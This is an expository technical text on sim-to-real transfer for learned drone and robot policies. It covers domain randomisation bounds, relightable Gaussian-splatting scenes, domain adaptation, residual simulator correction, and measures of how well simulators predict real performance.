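Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out limits on how badly a policy trained this way can do in the real world. They measure its shortfall from the best possible policy:

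shortfall(π) = J*_real − J_real(π)

A policy's shortfall is the difference between its real-world return and J*_real, the highest return any policy could achieve in the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this shortfall the sim-to-real gap, but it differs from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's returns in simulation and in the real world. A drone that stays on the ground has no performance gap because it does equally badly in both, but it has a large shortfall.

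Suppose the simulator has M equally likely worlds, the real world is one of them, and some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every world. Randomised training finds the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most C. Its M shortfalls therefore add up to at most M × C. Since none of them can be negative, its shortfall in any single world, including the real one, is at most M × C.

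To find a value for C, the paper constructs a policy that learns about its world as it goes and acts on what it has learned. For a flight of H decisions, each worth a reward of at most 1, the result is

shortfall ≤ constant × D × √(M³ H log(MH))

where D, the diameter, is a limit on how many steps the policy needs on average to get from any state to any other by the best route. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H. If the flight is 100 times as long, the total loss permitted by the bound is about 10 times as large, and the loss per decision is about a tenth of what it was. If any two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify its world early, and the shortfall grows only with powers of log H. The proof depends on memory, because a policy without it has no way to work out which world it is in.

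Real settings such as friction or brightness vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the exact real value is zero. The bound for this case uses the probability p of drawing a world within a distance ε of the real one:

shortfall ≤ C / p + L × ε

L limits how fast the policy's return can change between nearby worlds. Wide ranges also have a drawback under this formula. If engineers double the range of five settings and draw evenly from each, only 1/32 as many draws land near the real world, and the first term becomes 32 times as large.

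These results describe how the shortfall grows, but they guarantee little about a particular flight. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound for M worlds is below H, the worst possible loss, only when H exceeds D² × M³. With ten worlds and a diameter D of 10, that requires more than 100,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, the flight would last about 2.8 hours, much longer than most small drones can stay in the air. The actual shortfall may be far smaller than the bound.

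The assumptions also exclude much of what makes drones crash. A limited diameter means that the policy can always return to any earlier state, but a drone with broken rotors can't take off again. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. They also assume that the policy observes the true state at every step and that the worlds differ in how that state changes. This covers unknown wind or mass but not a pane of glass that the sensors miss, because the observed state is then wrong. Finally, they assume that the real world is in the simulator's set.

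### Wide ranges and good averages

Randomising over a wider range can make a policy fly more slowly than it needs to. The courtyard drone detects a wall from 5 metres and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it can fly at up to 5.5 metres per second and still stop in time. Suppose its makers aren't sure of the braking figure and train it on values from 2 to 4. A policy that can't tell which value applies must stay below 4.5 metres per second to be safe across this range. If the range starts at 1, the limit falls to 3.2 metres per second, 42% slower than the real drone could safely fly. A policy with memory could recover some of this speed by braking gently early in the flight and observing the result.

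Training for the highest average return does not even ensure that the policy will be safe throughout the range. Suppose a fast policy scores 1 when it finishes an inspection and 0 when it crashes, and a cautious policy always finishes but scores 0.9 because it takes longer. If 5% of the training worlds contain a pane that the drone cannot detect, and the fast policy crashes in all of them, the averages are

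fast: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

cautious: 0.9

Training selects the fast policy. An engineer who looks only at the average will see a 95% success rate, but a customer with a glass courtyard will see a crash on every flight. The choice changes if more than 10% of the worlds contain such a pane, or if a crash scores −2 instead of 0, which lowers the fast policy's average to 0.85. The engineers, not the algorithm, set the share of worlds with a pane and the score for a crash.

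### Coverage, and what the simulator has no setting for

Suppose engineers choose ranges for five settings, and each range covers 90% of the conditions that the drone will meet. If the settings vary independently in the real world, the chance that all five are within range at once is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If five settings vary independently and the training range for each covers 90% of conditions, about two flights in five will have at least one condition outside its range. With twenty settings, only 12% of flights would be inside every range. To keep 90% of flights inside every range, each range would have to cover 97.9% of conditions with five settings and 99.5% with twenty.

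Real conditions are rarely independent. A low sun usually comes with warm light and long shadows. The joint coverage of the five ranges is 90% if the same unusual evenings account for all the misses, and 50% if no two misses ever coincide. A drone can still work outside the range it was trained on, and a policy trained up to 80,000 lux will probably manage at 85,000. It can also fail inside the ranges, because some combinations are rare in training. The worst tenth of all five ranges comes up together in only 1 draw in 100,000, or about ten times in a million training flights.

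These figures hold only if the simulator has a setting for each condition that matters. If its renderer cannot produce mirror reflections, the training covers none of the glass courtyards, however wide the ranges of the other settings are.

Sadeghi and Levine's drone had this problem with a glass door. It had flown past furniture and through an opening in a wall, but it crashed into the door, which reflected the hallway behind the drone. They write that there had been no such structures in training. Their random wall textures did include glass, but these textures were pictures on opaque surfaces, so they could have the colour of glass but couldn't reflect the hallway.

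Depth-based training can have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues' ray-casting renderer treats every surface as solid, so varying the shape or tilt of the opening doesn't train the drone to handle a pane of glass that its sensor misses. Their drone did fly through a real, irregular opening of a kind it had not trained on, but the training had varied the opening's shape.

Randomising one condition in training can sometimes prepare a policy for another that was left out. Wu and colleagues never trained their drone on moving openings, yet it followed and passed through frames moved by hand. They credit randomisation, which had varied how the drone and the opening moved relative to each other. In the drone's camera, an opening moving left looks much as it would if the drone were being pushed right. In simulated tests with openings moving at 3 metres per second or more, the policy trained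 with randomisation kept the opening in view, while a policy that learned from the same teacher without randomisation lost sight of it.

The courtyard firm could approximate glass by deleting random patches from its simulated depth images. This would prepare the planner for the holes that some sensors produce at a window. It would not prepare the planner for a sensor that measures the desk behind the pane, because that reading is smooth and plausible even though it is wrong. The firm could simulate this too, by making some walls solid but invisible to the sensor. But unless the readings distinguished these walls from real openings, the planner could only learn to slow down before every opening or avoid openings altogether.

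### Better ways to choose the ranges

Automatic domain randomisation, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, widens the range of the random physics step by step as the policy becomes successful. OpenAI's Akkaya and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The courtyard drone might begin in even daylight and train with a slightly lower sun each time it mastered the previous conditions. Engineers then don't have to guess a fixed range, which could be too narrow, or so wide that an untrained policy learns nothing from it. But the ranges widen according to what the policy can handle, so they may not cover the real conditions.

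Adversarial training replaces the random draw with an opponent. In the version by Pinto and colleagues, a second policy learns to push the robot off balance while the main policy learns to withstand it. Applied to a simulator's settings, the objective becomes

max_π min_ξ J_ξ(π)

so the policy's score is its return in the worst world that the opponent can find. In the example with hidden panes, the fast policy now scores 0 and the cautious one 0.9, so training selects the cautious one. An opponent without limits can ruin the training, however. If it may glaze every opening or raise a hurricane, the best response is to stay on the ground. Engineers can restrict the opponent to conditions they consider realistic, or they can train for the average over the worst 10% of draws. On that measure, the fast policy scores 0.5, because it crashes in half of those draws, and the cautious policy again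 scores 0.9. Engineers can also use such an opponent after training, to search for failures in a finished policy.

A third approach is to fit the ranges to real data. This makes draws near the real world more common, which directly reduces the first term of Chen, Hu and colleagues' bound. If p rises from 1% to 20%, that term drops from 100 × C to 5 × C. Chebotar and colleagues used real-world data to infer the simulator's parameters. Tiboni and colleagues estimated the best ranges from a set of recordings made beforehand, which avoids running a half-trained policy on a real robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) formalises this offline version, again assuming that the unknown real environment belongs to the simulator's set.

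According to Aljalbout and colleagues, Tiboni's method can even compensate for effects that the simulator does not model. That is plausible for physics, where a wider range of drag might cover the effect of unsimulated turbulence, but much less so for glass. If the courtyard firm fitted its ranges to recordings from glass façades, the fit might treat the walls missing from the data as heavy sensor noise, and the drone would learn to rely less on its sensor even near brick walls. If the recordings came only from brick buildings, the fit would narrow the ranges to values that suit brick.

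All these methods choose values for settings that already exist. None of them trains the planner on a reflected courtyard or a desk behind a window unless the firm first adds realistic glass to its simulator or collects readings from real panes.

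## Training on reconstructed real places and real data

The firm could photograph a real courtyard and turn the photographs into a training scene instead of modelling one by hand. Its drone would then train among the walls, plants and clutter of an actual site, but the scene would also keep the light from the day of the photographs. Engineers can also use real images and flight logs to change how a network responds to simulated images, or to correct the simulator.

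### How photographs become a training scene

3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob is densest at its centre μ and fades outwards:

G(x) = exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The matrix Σ sets the blob's size, stretch and orientation, so one blob can be a flat disc on a wall and another a thin needle along a twig. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour, and the colour can vary with the viewing direction.

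A program first works out where the camera was for each photograph. It then renders the blobs from those positions, compares the result with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs until the two agree. To render a pixel, it sorts the blobs along the line of sight from nearest to farthest and adds up their colours:

C = Σ_i c_i α_i × (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) … (1 − α_{i−1})

Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i its opacity at that pixel. The product in brackets is the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.7 and the next one 0.5, they supply 70% and 15% of the pixel's colour, which leaves 15% for whatever is behind them.

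The program can also render views from positions where nobody took a photograph, so the drone can choose its own path. Training also requires fast rendering, so Huang and colleagues removed the blobs that contributed least to the image and rendered up to 30,000 small images a second. Lv, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* that neural radiance fields, an earlier technique, are too slow for this kind of training because they repeatedly query a learned model for every pixel.

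Blobs have no solid surface, so the simulator needs a separate rule for collisions. Lv and colleagues treat the centres of the blobs as a cloud of points and count a crash when the drone comes within 30 centimetres horizontally of any point at about its own height.

### Why the light of the capture day stays in the scene

The fitting program only has to make the blobs match the photographs. A photograph records the light leaving a surface, which depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. White paint that reflects 80% of the light, in shade at a quarter of full brightness, sends out 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units. Grey paint that reflects 20%, in full sun, also sends out 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units, so the blob stores the same value for both.

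If the sun moved round and lit the white wall fully, the wall should become four times as bright, but the blob doesn't contain the information needed to work that out. Shadows therefore become part of the surface colours, so engineers can brighten or tint the whole scene but can't move a shadow.

### How to separate surface colour from light

Lv and colleagues replace the single stored colour with a product of several terms:

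c_i = ρ_i × Σ_m L_m × O_{i,m} × d_{i,m}

ρ_i is the blob's diffuse surface colour, the colour it would have under plain white light. L describes the light arriving from the surroundings and is the same for all blobs in the scene. O_i describes which directions other objects block, and d_i covers local effects such as the direction the surface faces and light bouncing off its neighbours. The index m runs over spherical harmonics, smooth patterns on a sphere that can be added together to approximate how something varies with direction.

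The program calculates the blocking term from the scene's shape before it fits the colours. It divides the space into a grid and measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest surface along six axes. It marks a direction as blocked if the surface is closer than a set threshold. It then gives each blob a weighted average of the blocking values at the eight grid points around it.

The formula can explain a dark patch as either grey paint or shade. Lv and colleagues therefore estimate the light first. Because ordinary photographs don't capture the sun's full brightness, they use a pre-trained network to restore the missing range, convert the result into values of L, and hold these values fixed. The program then fits everything else to the photographs under that light, which makes it less able to store shadows as paint.

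Once the terms are separate, changing L changes the light on the whole scene without altering the trees or their surface colours. At the start of each training flight, the program rotates L about a vertical axis, scales its strength and tints it. The rotation changes the sun's compass direction but not its height. If the courtyard firm scanned its site at noon, these steps could give the scene an evening tint, but the sun would stay at its noon height.

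### Sixty flights in forests

Lv and colleagues scanned ten forest plots, each about 60 by 60 metres, with a handheld rig of two fisheye cameras, a lidar and a satellite receiver accurate to centimetres. They trained the drone in two phases, first under the original light and then with varied light, delays, position errors and camera tilt.

The drone detects obstacles with only a single colour camera and gets its position and speed from satellite signals and inertial sensors. The network controls only how fast the drone turns, which is less than the term "end-to-end" might suggest. A fixed rule sets the forward speed, which drops in tight turns, and a separate controller holds the height. The network therefore cannot stop the drone or make it climb over an obstacle.

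The team compared a policy trained only under the original light with one trained under varied light. They flew each ten times in each of three conditions, at a target speed of 10 metres per second:

| Light during the real flights | Trained under original light | Trained under varied light |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine with strong shadows | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overcast | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Twilight | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

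Training only under the original light brought the success rate in the simulator to about 90%. That rate predicted the success of flights under cloud fairly well, but it was a very poor predictor for flights at dusk.

Ten flights per condition is a small sample. If the two policies were equally good at twilight, chance would produce a gap this large in about 7% of such comparisons. The difference in total successes, 18 of 30 against 26 of 30, is harder to attribute to chance. The varied light may not explain all of it, because the first policy may also have been trained without the second phase's other variations, such as delays and position errors. But light is the most likely explanation for most of the difference, since those affect a drone in any weather and the first policy succeeded in nine of ten flights under cloud.

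The published list of random settings for the training images includes none of the camera faults that come with dim light, such as image noise, motion blur and lagging exposure. The second policy still succeeded in eight of ten twilight flights. This suggests that a policy can tolerate some of these faults without being trained on them, at least among trees, which stand out as dark vertical shapes in most light. Lv and colleagues don't say whether they flew in any of the ten plots they had scanned.

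### Mirrors in a scene made of diffuse colour

The formula for c_i has no term for the direction of view, so each blob has the same colour from every side. The same point on a window, however, may reflect a planter to a drone on its left and the sky to a drone on its right, and no single colour matches both. Lv and colleagues did not test their method on shiny surfaces, but the equation rules out mirror-like reflections on the surface itself.

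Ordinary splatting lets the colour vary with viewing direction, though usually only smoothly, so it can produce a soft highlight on a car door but not the sharp reflection of a window frame. Both versions can also match the photographs by putting blobs where nothing exists. A reflection in a flat pane looks like a real object behind the glass, so the fitting program can build a phantom copy of the courtyard there, and new views of it will look right as long as the light stays the same.

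Relighting would make the reflection look wrong. If a west-facing pane reflects an east-facing brick wall across the courtyard, the phantom copy of that wall faces west. When the program moves the sun to the east, the real wall lights up and its reflection should too, but the program shades the phantom wall as if it faced away from the sun.

The collision rule is a greater danger to the courtyard drone, because it uses the centres of blobs to detect a crash. A clean pane barely shows in the photographs, so it may get hardly any blobs. In training, the drone could fly through the window into the phantom courtyard and still collect its full reward, so it could learn to fly into glass even if the photographs were perfect. The firm could prevent this by marking the panes by hand and adding them to the collision map.

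Other relighting methods estimate how rough each surface is, so they can represent shiny materials. Lv and colleagues judged these methods too slow to run in hundreds of training worlds at once. Leaving out shiny materials made little difference in a forest, where puddles are almost the only highly reflective surfaces.

### Aligning simulated and real features

Huang and colleagues also trained a colour-camera drone in splatted scenes, but dealt with differences in appearance mostly inside the network. They scanned ten arrangements of obstacles with an action camera, trained on nine and kept one for evaluation. The drone carried a cheaper, lighter industrial camera, so the simulated images differed from the real ones in lens distortion, colour and exposure. The simulated images also contained flaws from the reconstruction.

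Their random variation of the light was simple. For each blob's basic colour C, the program computed

C′ = αC + β + ε

with a scale α between 0.8 and 1.3, an offset β of at most 0.05 either way, and a little noise ε. This makes the scene brighter or darker but leaves every shadow where it was.

To deal with the remaining differences, they used adversarial domain adaptation, which trains two networks against each other. The first, the encoder, turns each image into a list of features z that the drone uses to steer. The second, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(z) that the features came from a simulated image. Its error is

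L_DA = −E_sim[ log D(z) ] − E_real[ log(1 − D(z)) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce this error. The program reverses the sign of the same correction before applying it to the encoder, so the encoder changes in a way that increases the error. If this works completely, the discriminator does no better than chance. The encoder also has to support good flying, so the program adds the discriminator's error to the usual training objective with a weight that the team tuned. The method needs a few minutes of unlabeled video from the drone's own camera.

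In the test of visual style described earlier, random colours alone lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 71%, alignment alone lowered it to 54%, and the two together lowered it to 40%. The alignment had used none of the five styles in the test. Random colours alone, however, made simulated and real features easier to separate. In real flights, the policy trained with random colours alone did not transfer, while the one trained with alignment alone could navigate but often hit foliage and other complex obstacles. The team reports the flight results as ticks and crosses, without counts.

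The flight under rapidly switching lamps used the combined method. Training had covered brightness changes of only 20% to 30%, and turning off the lights in a room usually changes its brightness by much more. The drone therefore probably coped with light well outside its training range, unless its camera's exposure control compensated for part of the change.

Alignment can also go wrong when the two sets of images show different things. Suppose the courtyard firm's video is full of glass and its simulated scenes contain none. To make the two sets indistinguishable to the discriminator, the encoder must give the glass images features that also occur in simulation, and the closest match to a clean pane may be an opening. The drone would then mistake the window for an opening, even though its features were well aligned. The firm would need simulated and real scenes with roughly the same contents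 before trying to match their appearance.

There is no direct comparison between alignment and relighting. Huang and colleagues' drone succeeded in eight of ten real flights, the same rate as Lv and colleagues' drone at twilight and in sunshine. However, Huang and colleagues' drone was limited to 2 metres per second, and the two drones flew in different surroundings.

### Inputs that differ less between simulator and reality

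Engineers can also choose inputs that keep differences in appearance between simulation and reality from reaching the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues describe depth images and point clouds as common choices because they have a smaller reality gap than colour images. They also list tracked points, distinctive points on objects, and the internal features of large pre-trained vision networks as options.

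There is a mathematical reason why this helps. Let φ be any processing step, such as one that reduces a colour image to an outline. For the usual measures D of how far apart two distributions are, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D( φ(O_sim) ‖ φ(O_real) ) ≤ D( O_sim ‖ O_real )

so processing can shrink the perception gap but never widen it. A small gap is not enough, however. A step that turned every image black would remove the gap completely, and the drone would be blind. Depth images keep the shape of a wall and drop its colour, which suits most obstacles but not glass.

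The inequality holds only if the same step processes both simulated and real images. Many simulators skip that step and give the policy a perfect depth image or outline. On the real drone, the policy gets the output of a real sensor or network, including its errors, so the inequality no longer limits the gap between simulated and real inputs.

Depth cameras have a good record in flight. Lv and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a depth-camera policy that flew indoors and outdoors at 7 to 23 metres per second with a 90% success rate. The tests differed too much to support a ranking, but the results are no reason to prefer a colour camera where a depth camera works. Colour cameras are more attractive on very light drones, or where sunlight overwhelms the depth camera's infrared projector.

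A mask contains less information than a depth image because it keeps only the outline of one kind of object. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly through a tilted slot with 6 centimetres of clearance on each side. Its policy receives masks of the slot from two forward cameras angled 45 degrees to the left and right. The team chose masks because they keep the shape of the gap, leave out texture, lighting and motion blur, and are very quick to render. In simulation, the policy's success rate peaked at 89%, and the policy could also fly the drone through elliptical, triangular and trapezoidal openings it had never trained on.

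The team then flew a real drone through a real slot tilted by 45, 60, 70 and 80 degrees, at a top speed that averaged 3.5 metres per second. A motion-capture system, which tracks markers with cameras around the room, measured the positions of the drone and the slot. A program then used these positions to draw the mask that an ideal camera would have produced. Because the masks did not come from the drone's own cameras, the flights did not depend on the room lights.

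Gerdpratoom and colleagues call this a limitation and say it leaves out the flaws of perception. The flights are evidence that the policy can handle real motors, air and computing delays, but they provide no evidence about light. Wu and colleagues' earlier slot-flying drone, which found the slot with a real camera, did worse from a distance when the slot's frame was unlit.

### Mixing real and simulated data

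Co-training uses real and simulated examples together, with an objective such as

L = w × L_real + (1 − w) × L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are the average errors on the two kinds of data and w is the weight of the real data. Real examples are usually scarce, so the weight matters. With 200 real examples and 19,800 simulated ones, real data makes up 1% of the total. Raising w to 20% gives each real example about 25 times the influence of a simulated one. The network can then benefit from real sensor errors, but it may also memorise the few places where somebody recorded them.

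Most of the evidence that Aljalbout and colleagues cite for co-training comes from robot arms. For example, Torne and colleagues trained a camera-based policy on a mixture of simulated practice and real demonstrations, and it did better than one trained on simulation alone. Niu and colleagues instead used a small set of real data to penalise what the policy learned from simulated steps whose physics differed sharply from reality.

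A drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 also used a gate detector trained on mixed data. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it beat the other autonomous entries and three human world champions. A network reduces each image from the drone's single camera to a mask of the racing gates. A program then finds the gates' corners in the mask and calculates the drone's position from them.

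The team trained this network on real images labelled by hand and on synthetic images. A program made each synthetic image by stretching and rotating a picture of a gate and pasting it onto a photograph of a warehouse, car park or empty hall. It then shifted the hue, saturation and brightness of the gate and the background separately and added noise. The real images showed how gates looked through the actual lens, while the synthetic images added backgrounds and lighting missing from the real ones.

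The later stages can also check a mask for errors. On ten recorded flights, electrical interference from a badly placed cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The network found no gates in the corrupted parts of an image, and the program rejected corners far from their expected positions. The drone completed the course on one flight with half of its images corrupted. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

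### Correcting the simulator from real flights

Some simulator errors come from a wrong value, such as an incorrect mass for the drone, which engineers can correct by measuring the real one. Others come from physics or sensor behaviour that the simulator leaves out. For these, engineers can fit a residual model, which predicts the difference between the simulator and reality, and add its output to the simulator's.

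The best-known example in flight is Swift, the racing drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. It raced three human champions on a 75-metre indoor lap with seven gates, won 15 of 25 races, and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten defeats, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

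Swift tracked its position by visual-inertial odometry and corrected the drift whenever a network detected the corners of a gate. A second, small network turned the resulting position, speed and orientation into commands. It trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation.

The team then flew the real drone round the track three times, about 50 seconds of flight in all, while a motion-capture system recorded its true movement. From this they fitted two residual models:

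estimated state = true state + r(true state)

acceleration = simulated acceleration + a(state, thrust command)

The first correction, r, imitates the errors of the position tracking. These errors vary from lap to lap, so the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model from which a program can draw many plausible error curves. Each curve changes smoothly along the flight, as real drift does, whereas independent noise would jump around and average out. The second correction, a, adjusts the simulated physics. It was nearly the same every time, so the program averaged the five most similar moments in the recordings. The control network trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator and then raced using only the drone's onboard sensors.

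Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation how much the corrections helped. When they added realistic errors to the sensing or the physics, three alternatives to Swift, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, failed to complete a single lap. The comparison was uneven because only Swift had used real data, so the team gave the alternatives the same model of the sensing errors. The alternatives improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

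This accuracy applies to one track under one set of conditions. The correction r depends only on the drone's position, speed and orientation, not on light. If someone dimmed the hall, longer exposures would blur the images and increase the drift, but the model would still produce the smaller errors it had learned in the brighter hall. The gate detector stayed unchanged during this stage of training, so it could not adapt either.

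Kaufmann and colleagues write that human pilots cope with changes in lighting, which can markedly alter how a track looks. Swift, by contrast, can fail if its surroundings look different from how they did in training. They suggest addressing this by training both the gate detector and the model of sensing errors in varied conditions. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, whose laboratory later built the Abu Dhabi winner, listed changing light among the challenges that a system like Swift would have to meet before it could beat people in any racing environment.

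Motion capture is also impractical at most sites where drones work, and the Abu Dhabi organisers banned it. Bahnam and colleagues used the gates as a reference instead. After a flight, their program calculated where the gates should have appeared in each image from the drone's estimated position, and compared this with the detector's mask. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered. Because the flexible camera mount shifted after every crash or repair, the program then searched for the camera angles that gave the highest score. In one test on a real flight, 40 rounds of this search raised the score from 0.64 to 0.78 and recovered the angles to within about a degree.

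This procedure corrects the drone's position estimate and does not change the simulator. The team had trained its control network with widely randomised physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position. Simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crash rates less well. The team attributes this to errors in visual position tracking that the simulator did not model accurately. Swift's first correction was meant to add errors of this kind to its simulator.

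The courtyard firm could fit a residual model to its depth sensor's errors. It would survey the position of every pane, fly the drone slowly past the glass, and record the difference between the measured and true distances. A model that used only the drone's position and speed would reproduce the sensor's errors in that courtyard at that hour. To predict errors in other places or at other times, the firm would also have to record the angle to the glass and the brightness on each side of it, and repeat the flights at noon, at dusk and with the office lights on.

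## Testing whether a simulator predicts real performance

Even if the courtyard firm fits its simulator closely to recordings from one site, the simulated success rates may not match real ones. Engineers can check this directly by running several finished policies in the simulator and on the real drone, with the same layouts, starting points and goals, and comparing the success rates. These trials test the rendering, the sensors, the physics and the policy's reactions together. They also use the flying time that the simulator was meant to save, so engineers often add measures that need less of it.

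### Correlation, ranking and absolute error

Let x_i be the score of policy i in simulation and y_i its score in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

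Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. The coefficient is 1 when the points (x_i, y_i) lie on a rising straight line, and close to 0 when real scores don't tend to rise or fall as simulated scores rise. Because any rising line gives a coefficient of 1, the coefficient doesn't measure how far the simulated scores are from the real ones.

The table compares two simulators on four policies, with invented scores:

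| | Real drone | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 45% | 90% | 41% |
| Policy B | 40% | 80% | 43% |
| Policy C | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Policy D | 30% | 60% | 34% |
| Correlation with real scores | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average error | | 37.5 points | 3.25 points |

Every score from Simulator 1 is twice the real score, but the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. A firm that only wants the best of the four policies should use Simulator 1, because Simulator 2 wrongly ranks policy B first. But if the firm has promised that at least 80% of inspections will succeed, using Simulator 1 would lead it to approve policies A and B, which both fail more than half the time in reality. With Simulator 2, it would correctly reject all four. The average error in the last row is the performance gap, averaged over the policies.

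Halving every score from Simulator 1 would correct the scores for these four policies, but the firm knows the ratio only from real flights, and a fifth policy might have a different one. Suppose the failures in real flights come from window panes that the simulator leaves out. A planner that slows down near windows might then score 60% in simulation and 55% in reality.

The correlation also depends on which policies are included. Suppose three policies score 90%, 85% and 80% in simulation and 80%, 85% and 90% in reality. The simulator ranks them in reverse order, and the correlation is −1. Adding a broken policy that scores 0% in both raises the correlation to 0.98.

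Measures of ranking are harder to fool in this way. The simplest is the number of pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, use a version called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which takes account of how much each mistake matters:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j ( |y_i − y_j| × w_ij )

N is the number of policies, and w_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these differences over all policies. Simulator 1 scores 0, the best possible value. Simulator 2 scores 0.05 because each policy is in one wrongly ordered pair, and the real scores in each of those pairs differ by 5 points. MMRV can also be low simply because all the policies perform about equally well in reality. Like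 the correlation, it does not take absolute scores into account.

### Replay error and image similarity

Replaying a real flight's commands in the simulator needs only that flight's log. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error as the average squared distance between simulated and real states over the T steps of the flight:

E_replay = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ s_t(sim) − s_t(real) ‖²

The replay uses no policy or camera images, so it tests only the physics. A simulator that showed glass walls as matt could still reproduce a flight past them perfectly. The measure can also make a useful simulator look bad, because small errors build up when no controller corrects them. When Jain and colleagues replayed commands for a robot arm, the simulated motion drifted further from the real motion with velocity commands than with position commands, so they tested only policies that output positions.

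Image-similarity scores compare simulated pictures with real ones. For matched pairs, a common choice is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

where MSE is the average squared difference in brightness per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a simulator leaves out a vertical cable 2 pixels wide in a 640 by 480 image, and the cable differs from its background by 100 brightness levels. The PSNR is about 33 decibels. If the simulator includes the cable but makes the whole image 10 levels too bright, the PSNR falls to 28. The image without the cable gets the better score, although it is the one that would mislead a drone.

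The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure instead of single pixels. The Fréchet and kernel inception distances (FID and KID) compare sets of images using features from a pre-trained network. They can be used without matched pairs, but they don't measure whether each window is in the right place.

Jain and colleagues compared visual and physical errors more directly. They gave a policy real camera images while the arm followed the simulator's physics, and its performance did not drop. When they gave the same policy simulated images while the arm followed real physics, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. They suspect that slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which people would hardly notice, caused the drop.

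### Nine navigation models in one scanned room

Kadian and colleagues tested Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, with a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. They set up three layouts of tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the simulator. The robot received the distance and direction to a goal and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it.

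All nine navigation models had trained in simulated copies of other buildings. Some used colour images, some depth images, and some depth that a network had estimated from colour. They also differed in the simulator settings used for training. Each model drove five routes in each layout, three times per route, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

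The team scored the runs by success rate and by SPL, which also rewards short routes. Under SPL, a successful run scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed run scores 0.

With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real performance was only 0.18 for success and 0.603 for success weighted by path length (SPL). All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, though their real success rates varied widely. Ranking the models by their simulated SPL put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

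One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat then measured the simulated step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The models learned to use this shortcut during training, and some of their routes were shorter than the shortest legal one.

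Kadian and colleagues then searched for better settings by testing the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. The average SPL of the nine models was 0.67 in the original simulator, 0.57 on the real robot and 0.52 in the retuned simulator, so the new settings replaced an overestimate with a smaller underestimate.

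These improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the settings using the same runs that produced the figures. Zero movement error worked best, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of those errors did not match their robot. With only nine policies, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and that does not account for the search over settings. The result also depended on a good scan. Removing 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

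### Newer simulators and reconstructed scenes

Jain and colleagues used Gaussian splatting to build test scenes for a robot arm from videos a few minutes long. They compared general-purpose policies in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each pair. Their paper names four policies and lists settings for a fifth. The correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. In LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes, nearly all of these policies scored between 90 and 95%, which was too close together to separate those that were good on the real arm from those that were poor. Scores in the original Habitat simulator were also too close together to separate policies.

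The reconstructed scenes reached this accuracy only after the team trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. Without this adaptation, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. A firm that wanted to use such a test as evidence about its drone would have to fly the adapted policy or show that the adaptation had not changed how the drone flies.

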